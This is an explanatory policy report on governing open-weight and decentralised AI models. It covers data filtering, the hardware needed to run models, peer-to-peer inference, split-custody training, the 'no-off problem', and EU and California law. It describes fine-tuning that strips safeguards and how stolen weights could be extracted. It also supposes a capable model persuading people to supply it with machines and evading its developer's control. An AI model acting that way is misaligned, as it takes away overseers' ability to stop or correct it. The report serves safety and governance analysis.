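In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from all the text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, between 8 and 10 percent of the total. A milder version used a second program to recover harmless documents for the last phase of training. Even with both programs, filtering used less than 1 percent of the compute needed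 for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer got 46 percent of the original questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

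The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after initial training. Harmless training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the filtered knowledge either, although it quickly disabled the safeguards in the other models.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the real obstacle to be collecting good text, since someone able to carry out 100 steps of training can probably carry out many thousands. The harmless question set and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool finds. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. The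 models were small and had much less training than competitive models of their size, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would protect a leading model.

#### Later results

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied the effect of model size by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical tokens rather than whole documents, so the rest of an article could stay in the training data.

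Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Discarding whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of about 30. On two medical exams, the filtered model scored about as well as guessing, while its results in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight loss in biology.

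The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine later. To measure that difficulty, Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In the largest models, restoring the lost ability took 13 times as much further training after token filtering as after unlearning. But the amount of retraining needed shrank relative to the original training as the models grew.

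*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It studies models with up to 3 billion weights that learn from proteins instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but barely affected their predictions for others, and the effect again grew with model size. But further training restored the lost ability with a modest amount of computing. Larger models needed more, so filtering might be a serious obstacle in much larger ones, though nobody has shown this.

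Differences in how easily data can be obtained may explain the apparent conflict between the two biology studies. O'Brien and colleagues expected suitable text to be hard to collect, whereas most of the relevant protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to dangerous data or to the models may also be necessary. Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer control access to the model, so only access to the data can still be controlled.

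Developers might get more protection by suppressing knowledge during training as well as filtering it out of the training data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medical knowledge in a model with 1 billion weights. Raising the model's medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much additional training text as it did after filtering alone. The result is promising, but the largest open models are about a thousand times larger.

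All these methods work during initial training, so whoever chooses the data decides whether to use them. In a project like Covenant-72B, the central team chooses the data, although a peer that secretly added other text could put back some of what the team had removed.

### Licences and repositories after release

A licence can forbid harmful uses, as BLOOM's does, or leave use almost unrestricted, as the Apache licence does. To enforce a restriction, the rights holder has to find out who broke it and sue them. This may work against a company that sells a product, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who runs a copy in private. Tse and colleagues note that the restrictions often get lost when people upload modified versions, so later users may not know about them.

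Repositories can act faster than courts. In 2022 Hugging Face, the best-known repository for open models, blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board. A repository can also ask for identification before a download, or look for modified versions of withdrawn models. Researchers have developed ways to trace a variant to its original model and to mark weights so that copies remain recognisable. A determined person can defeat both methods, but they make it harder to spread a withdrawn model under a new name.

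These controls are more powerful when most people use the same repository. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. If the purchase goes through, the company that designs most AI chips will also own the main place to find models to run on them. Hugging Face could then impose a rule on most downloads without waiting for other sites to agree, and a government would have one company to approach.

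Nvidia has little commercial reason to restrict downloads, because it sells more chips when more people run their own models. It might also be tempted to promote models that run best on its hardware. A developer that Hugging Face turned away could use ModelScope, a Chinese repository, or let users share the files directly with each other. A dominant repository can therefore make a model much harder for casual users to find, but it can't stop determined users from getting it.

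### How much hardware it takes to run a model

Restricting access to hardware is a difficult way to control a downloaded model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators to train and only a few to run.

Memory sets the minimum. A B200 has 180 gigabytes, so for a model with 1 TB of weights:

1,000 GB ÷ 180 GB ≈ 5.6

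Six B200s can hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and a standard server with eight B200s has 440 gigabytes left for this. The weights alone take 13 of the older H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. Storing the weights with half as many bits would halve the memory they need, usually with some loss of quality.

The clusters in Barnett's estimate are 1,250 to 12,500 times larger than one eight-chip server, so rules designed to catch training can easily miss the server. For example, seven B200s have 1,260 gigabytes of memory and are slightly slower than 16 H100s, which puts them just below both registration limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Their owner could run a 1-terabyte model without registering. Halving the limits would catch this cluster but miss three B200s running a model half the size.

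Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. If such a model existed, governments would have to monitor even small computing clusters, which he considers much harder than restricting training.

Kryś and colleagues are less worried about the release of weights itself. They argue that it doesn't immediately spread a model's abilities on a large scale, because serving many people still takes data-centre hardware. If one eight-chip server can answer 200 people at once, a service with a million simultaneous users would need 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips, which is as many as a large training run uses. The owners of a service that large would be easy to find.

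Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different dangers. Flooding social media with propaganda or attacking thousands of companies at once takes a lot of computing power, which the attacker may have to rent from a company that can refuse. Someone seeking help with one weapon may need only a few good answers from a model, so control over large data centres is least useful against the misuse that people fear most.

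Renting makes small-scale use even easier. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running these models takes substantial compute and expertise. That is probably true of groups that want their own hardware, but a small group can rent a single server by the hour.

How much a compute provider can see depends on what the customer rents. A company that hosts the model itself can read the requests, add filters and close accounts, while one that rents out bare chips sees little more than how busy they are. Customer checks would at least identify the customer, and Tse and colleagues count them among the main controls that remain after release. But rules written with training in mind have thresholds far too high for overseeing the use of published models. The American limit on remote access by Chinese companies is equivalent to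 about 758 H100s, which together are roughly 40 times as fast as a server with eight B200s.

### Peer-to-peer inference

People without a server can pool smaller machines to run a model. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network could run a model with no obvious point where anyone could intervene. Two existing systems come close to this, to different degrees.

*Petals* (Borzunov et al., 2022) lets volunteers run large open models as a pipeline, with each machine holding some of the layers. The user's computer finds a chain of machines that covers all the layers, and if one drops out, the computer looks for another with the same layers. Petals ran BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, at about one token per second on consumer graphics cards. A 1 TB model would need at least 42 cards with 24 GB of memory each.

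Petals splits a model across volunteers' computers because home computers have little memory. This doesn't prevent copying, since the weights are already public. Each volunteer can refuse to serve a model or leave the network, but users can keep running the model as long as other machines cover the missing layers. The closest thing to a central control is the short list of known machines that newcomers contact first. Shutting down those machines would make the network harder to join until someone published a new list, and people can also set up private networks.

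Petals is a poor choice for someone with something to hide. It is slow, and it processes the user's requests on strangers' machines, whose owners may be able to recover some of the text. A criminal would usually do better to rent one server.

Chutes, which runs on Bittensor's Subnet 64, is faster and easier to control. Miners supply data-centre chips, and customers reach open-weight models through an ordinary online service with accounts. The service's operators can close a customer's account or remove a model for everyone without the miners' agreement, while a miner can only withdraw its own chips. Bittensor's triumvirate can stop new TAO from flowing into the subnet, which would reduce the miners' income but not switch off their machines. Chutes therefore has decentralised compute but central control over access, and a government that wanted it to drop a model could start with the operators.

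### Whether publishing a model adds risk

If nobody can undo a release, it matters whether the release makes the world more dangerous than it already was. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk. To assess it, they ask six things about each kind of misuse:

1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How great is the risk without open models?
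3. What defences already exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could people defend themselves against the added risk?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the assessment assume?

For example, an open model that can write convincing fraudulent emails adds little risk if closed models and human fraudsters already produce plenty of them and spam filters catch the open model's emails equally well. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. They judged that open models added little to the risk of automated hacking but had clearly made it easier to produce fake intimate images of real people. The judgement on hacking is now out of date because models have improved greatly since early 2024. Z.AI's precautions with GLM-5.3 show that even a company committed to open weights takes that risk seriously.

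The answer also depends on what an open model is compared with. Tse and colleagues would require the most testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones and only light measures for those well below them. But closed models keep improving, so an open model could qualify for light measures in 2027 with abilities that would have caused widespread alarm in 2024. And if safeguards prevent criminals from getting help from a closed model, its existence is a weak reason to release an equally capable open model that could give them that help.

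Successive releases create a similar problem. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, even as the total risk keeps rising. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, would make the trend easier to see.

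#### How far open models lag behind

The gap between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open one is the time available to prepare. O'Brien and colleagues put it at six to twelve months, using estimates from 2024. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025, and a year later Maiwald and colleagues described it as "a few months".

The best closed models still score clearly higher than the best open-weight ones. In late September 2026, the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the best open-weight model, and 45 for GLM-5.3. A gap in points can't be converted directly into months, and the delay may be longer or shorter for a particular ability such as hacking. But a government that learns of a dangerous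 ability in a closed model should probably plan for an open model to have it within a year.

Some defences work whichever model a criminal uses. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, software makers can repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and schools can teach people to recognise manipulation. Open models can also help defenders, who can run them on their own machines and adapt them without a company's permission. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities. A delay of a few months is enough to repair many programs, but not to introduce DNA checks in every country.

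#### Scrutiny and competition

Publishing a model's weights can be worthwhile even if the model could cause harm. It lets researchers outside the company check the developer's claims, look for hidden flaws and study the model's internal workings, much of which is impossible through an API. *Deep Ignorance* published its filtered and unfiltered models so that others could test the safeguard. But weights alone allow only part of this scrutiny, because outsiders can't reproduce a model or fully establish why it behaves as it does without the training data and code.

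Competition is the other main argument for publishing weights. Several companies can host the same open model and compete on price, and a customer can move between them or run the model privately. Communities can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. The Decentralization Research Center interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to concentrated AI and found that these alternatives don't depend on matching the most capable models. If so, a developer could withhold its most dangerous models and still provide much of the benefit by publishing weaker ones.

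This competition currently depends on a few companies that can afford large training runs and choose to publish the resulting weights. Kryś and colleagues point out that if those companies stopped publishing, decentralised training would become more important as another source of open weights. A network like Covenant's could not train a replacement for the companies' best models today, but a government that persuaded every large company to keep its weights private would still have to deal with such networks.

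## Models whose weights are held in pieces by many parties

A developer can publish a model's weights or keep them on its own servers. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes a third arrangement, in which many participants each hold a piece of the model and nobody can assemble the whole. The participants would own the model jointly and share its revenue. Alexander Long founded the start-up Pluralis, whose researchers produced most of the evidence that such networks could work.

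Long's case is mainly economic. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and he doubts that companies will keep giving the results away. Pluralis' *A Third Path* adds that outsiders have no part in developing the next open model, because they depend on what wealthy companies release. Volunteers can't match those companies' computing power, but people who expect a share of the income might. But if any of them could copy the finished model, someone would soon serve it more cheaply from one data centre, making the shares worthless.

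### How Protocol Learning would work

1. Each participant offers a machine, and the network assigns it a stage, which is a few consecutive layers of the model. Several machines hold copies of each stage in case some leave.
2. The machines train the model as a pipeline and compress the traffic between stages.
3. Participants put down a deposit. Checkers repeat a random sample of the calculations, and anyone who submitted a false result loses the deposit.
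4. Participants earn credentials in proportion to the computing they contribute. A credential gives its holder the right to use the model, and the holder can transfer it.
5. After training, the same machines serve the model. A customer obtains access from credential holders, and each request passes through all the stages.
6. The owners share what customers pay.

The deposit has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. If faking a calculation saves a dollar and checkers repeat 2 percent of the work, a deposit of about $50 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Long acknowledges the drawback that participants need capital as well as a computer. He leaves the technical details of the credentials to later work, so it isn't clear, for example, how much the first owners' shares would shrink when others trained the model further.

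### What would make a model unextractable

Long's strict standard requires that no participant or group be able to obtain a usable copy of the model with less computing than training it from scratch would take.

Splitting the model isn't enough to meet this standard. A thief could copy one piece, leave, and rejoin under another name to receive a different piece, repeating this until they had them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this by continually changing the pieces, so that those from different times don't fit together.

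Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its result by 6 and the next begins by multiplying by 0.5. Together they multiply by 3. The two holders now agree on a random number, say 2. One changes its 6 to 12 and the other changes its 0.5 to 0.25, so the product is still 3. Next time they pick 5, which gives 60 and 0.05. A thief who copied the 12 earlier and gets hold of the 0.05 later will multiply by 0.6, which is wrong. In a real model, large matrices take the place of these numbers:

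(V·T) · (T⁻¹·U) = V·U

V is the matrix at the end of one stage, U is the matrix at the start of the next, and T is a random matrix that the holders delete after use. T⁻¹ undoes T, so the complete model works as before.

Anyone who took part in the latest change knows its T and can translate between adjacent versions. A thief therefore needs every stage within three consecutive versions. For a thief who controls a share *a* of the machines, in a model with S stages and r copies of each, Long and colleagues put the chance of success over N versions at

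1 − (1 − [1 − (1 − a)^(3r)]^S)^(N−2)

A model with 20 stages, 10 copies of each stage and a new version every 30 seconds goes through 115,200 versions in 40 days. The thief's chance of success is below one in a million with 1 percent of the machines, and about 98 percent with 3 percent of them. Extra copies also help the thief. With 30 copies of each stage, 1 percent of the machines would probably be enough. The formula assumes that the network keeps moving the thief's machines to new random positions. Confining each participant to one stage would be much safer, but a network that admits strangers may not detect when one person uses several names.

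Long and colleagues tested the method on small language models. Changing the pieces ten thousand times left the models' predictions almost unchanged, and changing them every 30 seconds slowed answers by about 3 percent. When the researchers combined pieces of a 1-billion-weight model from different times, the result was as useless as an untrained model. Repairing it took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train an equally good model from scratch.

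That is a strong deterrent, but it falls short of Long's standard, which would require more than 100 percent. Long and colleagues consider even 10 percent out of reach for individual thieves. They are probably right about leading models, but a rival company or a government could afford it. All the tests ran on single machines, without real participants or a real network. Protecting the weights also does not stop a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers.

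### Pluralis's run of May and June 2026

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a public test of the training half of the proposal. From 14 May to 23 June 2026, Pluralis and outside contributors trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. Contributors supplied 330 machines in total, with about 60 connected at any time. Most had consumer or workstation graphics cards, and each needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Contributors could therefore join with far less expensive hardware than the Covenant-72B run required.

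The model had seven stages, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Even so, the network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. As a share of its chips' theoretical speed, that was 63 percent of what a cluster of H100s achieves with a similar model. The training loss stayed close to that of a data-centre run over the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, the only part compared. The whole run used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixteenth of the compute used for Covenant-72B.

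This is good evidence that people with modest hardware can train a mid-sized model in pieces, but much weaker evidence that nobody can hold the whole model. Avraham and colleagues claim in their summary that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but their description of the run contradicts this. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, which contained 12 of the 32 layers, and kept four of its own machines in each of the five middle stages. Its machines also saved the model's state to cloud storage every 500 steps. The company must therefore have had all the pieces, and Avraham and colleagues concede that the run "was not decentralized".

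Contributors could not have assembled the model from the stages open to them, because they never received the first or last one. But this protection depended on Pluralis keeping those stages. The run probably did not test unextractability, because its published settings don't mention the random matrices and its training rule was AdamW, whereas Long and colleagues had tested the matrices in training with a different rule, Muon. The run also did not show how shared ownership would work, since the scores and rankings on its public dashboard did not give contributors a share in the model.

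### The no-off problem

A model split so that nobody can copy it may also be hard to stop. Long calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his own proposal. A company's managers can cut the power to their servers, but a split model keeps working as long as the remaining machines hold every piece between them. To stop it, participants have to withdraw at about the same time, even though each earns money by staying and newcomers can earn money by taking their places. Long also fears that a sufficiently capable model could persuade people to supply it with more machines.

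A simple calculation, which is not Long's, illustrates how much depends on the number of copies. Suppose a model has S pieces with r copies of each, and every holder leaves independently with probability p. A piece disappears only if all its holders leave, which has probability pʳ, so the model survives with probability

(1 − pʳ)^S

If a model is split into 20 pieces and each holder has a 50 percent chance of leaving, the model has a 7 percent chance of surviving with three copies of each piece, 53 percent with five and 98 percent with ten. Asking holders to leave is therefore unlikely to work against a network with many copies of each piece, even if half the holders agree.

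A coordinated group could stop the model more easily, because it needs to remove only one piece. In a network with 20 pieces and ten copies of each, the ten holders of any one piece could stop the model even if the other 190 holders carried on. But someone with a saved copy of that piece could restart the model, and the remaining holders might be able to train a replacement piece for less than a new model would cost.

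#### Why holders leave together

Real holders don't decide independently. They may rent from the same cloud company, live under the same government or depend on the price of the same token. If the ten copies of each piece belong to only three owners, each of whom withdraws all their machines at once, r is effectively 3, and the chance of survival drops from 98 percent to 7 percent. Shared interests can also keep holders in, since a rising token price gives them all a reason to stay.

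Around step 40,000 of the Pluralis run, a large group of contributors' machines left simultaneously, and the training loss rose before recovering within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues say such departures can come from one operator's decision, a failure at a compute provider or a network fault. The machines' specifications suggest that many were in data centres, where a hosting company could have switched off several at once. Half had at least 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a home computer, and 22 percent used the L40S, a data-centre graphics card.

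#### Who can still provide a stop

If each of the 60 contributors to the Pluralis run had left with probability one half, all five middle stages would still have had a contributor with a probability of 99.9 percent. Pluralis, however, could have halted the run alone in any of four ways:

- It could have switched off the eight machines that held the first stage.
- It could have stopped issuing credentials. An admission server called the Authorizer gave every machine a signed credential that soon expired, and the other machines rejected anyone without a valid one.
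- It could have stopped averaging the copies of each stage. Only Pluralis's machines did this, so the contributors' copies would have drifted apart.
- It could have closed the cloud storage from which new contributors downloaded their stage, so that nobody could replace those who left.

The cloud company could have closed that storage as well. A network that sells access also needs to receive customers' payments, and a government can order payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges not to handle them. Cutting off income doesn't turn off any machine, but it removes the reason Long gives for people to take part. The no-off problem therefore applies to the network Long wants to build, not to the one Pluralis has run, which could have been turned off.

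Long mentions that outsiders could also stop a run in an emergency by repeatedly joining the network and submitting bad updates until they ruined the model. This works only during training and only if the network's checks are imperfect, so sabotage becomes less reliable as the network gets better at catching cheats. If the checks were nearly perfect, Long thinks people might have to disrupt the communication lines instead.

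### Whether this arrangement lowers the overall risk

Despite the no-off problem, Long argues that Protocol Learning would make advanced AI safer overall, because it would be more transparent, its users would govern it together, and more people would have access. Kryś and colleagues agree that spreading AI could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power, but object that a true peer-to-peer network may leave nobody to hold accountable and no obvious place to intervene. They know of no clear solution.

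#### Transparency

Long's proposal would make the data, code and training methods public. He expects this to remove the danger of poisoned models, in which a company has hidden harmful behaviour or failed to notice it. Public data would help outsiders look for problems, but it would not reveal a backdoor that a participant planted during training.

An unextractable model would also be less transparent than an ordinary open-weight one, because outsiders couldn't examine its weights. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights and could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They recommend that varied participants monitor the model's behaviour and publish measurements. This monitoring could reveal a fault but wouldn't give anyone the power to correct it.

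#### Shared governance

Long's strongest argument is that participants who each hold only a piece of a model would have to cooperate to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. If unextractability works, this is an advantage over published weights.

The argument also assumes that the participants would decide responsibly. Long acknowledges that those with more computing power would have more influence, much as large token holders do in existing blockchain projects. Owners voting on a shutdown would also be voting on their own income. A company's managers have a similar conflict of interest, but a court or regulator can give them orders. If a model has thousands of owners in many countries, some known only by a cryptographic key, a regulator may find nobody who can carry out an order.

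#### Wider access

Small countries and individuals could contribute computing power and own part of a model they could not afford to train alone. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralised methods could let people train on private data without handing it over, which might produce models better suited to local needs.

Long also expects companies to race less once they see that cooperation produces better models. This seems doubtful, because a company can join a network and continue its own projects, and networks can compete with each other. If Long is right that payment could attract far more chips than any company owns, networks would build more powerful models than companies can, and the lack of an off switch would matter most for those models. Wider access is a good reason to expect less concentrated power, but it does little to prevent a dangerous model from running.

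### How a group could stop its own model

Splitting a model has one clear advantage over publishing it. If no one has a complete copy, the holders can in principle correct the model for every user at once or withdraw it for good. To withdraw it, they would have to delete their pieces as well as disconnect, or someone could collect the pieces later. The random matrices would make that harder, because an old copy of one piece would not work with the latest versions of the others.

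The holders would also need a way to decide. There are at least three designs:

- **A vote.** Participants vote on a proposal to stop, and their software stops processing requests if it passes. This is simple, but a vote takes time, many holders may not take part, and some could change their software to ignore the result.
- **A quorum of keys.** Machines accept one another only if they have a recent credential, and several independent organisations have to sign each renewal. If renewal needs five signatures out of seven, any three organisations can end the run by refusing to sign. The network then stops unless enough people want it to continue.
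- **A guarded piece.** A few named institutions hold the only copies of one stage, as Pluralis did with the first and last stages. If the institutions have to work together to run it, each can stop the model by withdrawing.

A quorum of keys looks like the most practical of these, because the Authorizer already issues credentials that expire and Pluralis would only have to split the signing key among several holders. It would still depend on participants running software that rejects expired credentials, since a group that agreed to accept them could carry on without the key holders. A guarded piece of the model is harder to evade because the other participants would lack it, but it gives a few institutions much of the power that Long wants to spread.

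No group appears to have tried any of these designs on a large language model. The closest example is Bittensor's emission switch, which also needs a quorum of keys but stops only income. A network could test its design by stopping a harmless model and measuring how long any part of the network continues to answer.

### Fingerprints and licences

Sentient, a company that develops open AI models, has a different scheme for earning money from a model that others can hold. The scheme, OML (open, monetisable and loyal), gives licensed hosts the complete weights, so it doesn't depend on keeping the model in pieces.

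Before handing over a copy, the owner trains secret questions and matching answers, called fingerprints, into the model. Each host puts down a deposit and needs permission to use the model. Checkers pose as customers and ask a host's service one of the secret questions. If the service gives the matching answer and the host has no permission, the host loses its deposit.

OML could discourage companies from selling a model without paying its owner. But it can only detect misuse, and only where a checker can query the model, so it would miss someone who runs a copy in private. A dishonest host might also weaken the fingerprints by training the model further. The main safety difference from split custody is that a host that loses its licence still has a working model.

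| Arrangement | Who has all the weights | Who can correct or withdraw the model | Who can inspect the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer | The developer | The developer and anyone it admits |
| Published weights | Anyone | Nobody, for copies that others already have | Anyone |
| Split custody, if it works as designed | Nobody | The participants, acting together | Nobody |
| OML | The owner and every licensed host | The owner can end a licence but can't remove the host's copy | The owner and every licensed host |

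## Who is legally responsible when no single developer controls the system

A regulator that wants a model corrected or withdrawn has to know whom to order. AI laws are generally written on the assumption that one organisation trained and released the model. This assumption holds for most models on the market, but it becomes doubtful when a team designs a training run that strangers carry out, and it may fail altogether when a network trains and sells a model with no company behind it. No court appears to have decided such a case about AI, but American courts have ruled on several blockchain systems whose creators claimed that nobody was in charge.

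### Whom AI laws address

#### The provider in the European Union

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the Act's definition of a provider as a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Providers outside the EU have the same duties, as do those who give their models away. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider. But the model must be supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which may exclude a hobbyist who shares a model for fun.

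A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Since this is hard to test, the Commission uses an indicative criterion that a model meets if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This criterion can misclassify models. A model trained only to transcribe speech is not covered by the rules even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model is covered even if its training took less than 10²³ FLOP.

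Providers of general-purpose models have five basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere

Above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, the provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

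The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so they are the best available guide to whom it would pursue.

#### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models don't need to keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, because a model's published weights reveal little about the data used to train it.

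The exemption has three conditions. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The weights must be public, along with information about the model's design and use. The provider must not charge for access, directly or indirectly. The Commission treats a model as paid if it is available only on the provider's own website and users see advertisements there. Providers may still charge for optional support. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

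A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, doesn't qualify. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, though this rule could be hard to apply. Some of the 13 restrictions in BLOOM's licence clearly meet it, but the ban on giving medical advice also covers harmless advice, so a regulator might find it too broad.

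#### The one-third rule for modifiers

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is again whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold: about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk.

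The new provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified version has it too, and the new provider takes on all the safety duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications were large enough to meet the criterion in 2025 and says the rule is mainly meant for future ones.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also recall a model from the market, though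 recalling published weights can only reduce further distribution. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay enforcement against model providers.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had published no training-data summary and had not taken part in informal talks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

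All of this depends on having a company to contact. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A network without a clear provider would be even harder to supervise, because nobody would make the declaration.

#### The frontier developer in California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to the "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property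 damage, in a single incident. Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models.

Covenant-72B is far too small for the Californian law to cover, but a model trained by a later network might not be. The word "initiated" in the law's definition seems to cover a team that launches a training run on other people's chips. The definition also requires that the same person used, or intends to use, the necessary compute, so the team could argue that the peers used it. Counting the team as the user is the more natural reading, since the team decides what the chips calculate, but this reading is untested.

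Two other parts of the law are hard to apply to a network. The strictest duties depend on the developer's own revenue, but a network might pay large sums to thousands of participants while the team that designed the run earned very little. Goodwin also lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, and if nobody controls the model, it is hard to say when it has evaded control.

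New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

### Three cases under the EU rules

#### A run like Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly five times the Commission's criterion, so it is very probably a general-purpose model. Work that the network rejected does not count towards the criterion, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that directly contributed to changes in the weights.

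Training compute could be harder to calculate for a larger network. To decide whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission counts all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to make the selection. By the same reasoning, a regulator could count the compute used by peers whose updates a validator rejected.

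Covenant AI is the most likely provider, since its team designed the model, chose its data and published the weights. The peers supplied computing power but did not release the model under their own names. When several people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, although it might choose the consortium itself. Applying this to an open network is an interpretation, since the Commission gives no example of a training run that strangers could join.

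The open-source exemption probably applies. The Apache licence meets the conditions, and the model's users pay nothing, even though the network paid the peers in tokens for training it. Covenant AI would then need only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. It could write both, because it chose the data. But peers could train on extra text without telling anyone, so even an honest summary might be incomplete.

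If some of the peers had left halfway through training and finished the model themselves, they would have added as much compute as had already been used. That is three times the limit for a modification, so whoever coordinated the breakaway group would probably have become the provider of its version. Using the right to leave with a copy of the model can therefore create legal duties.

#### A third party that fine-tunes the model

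Suppose an unrelated company fine-tunes Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 1.3 percent of the original compute. The company would not become a provider. To pass one third it would need roughly 367 billion tokens, 25 times as much text.

Covenant AI's own team fine-tuned the model on the same amount of text to make the official chat version. Because the original provider made the change, the Commission would treat the chat version as part of the same model's lifecycle, and Covenant AI's duties would extend to it. A stranger who does identical work takes on no duties as a model provider. It would be odd to hold Covenant AI responsible for a change it neither made nor knew about, so probably no one would have to document the new version. If the stranger offered it to the public as a chatbot, the separate rules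 for AI systems would still require the stranger to tell users they were talking to a machine.

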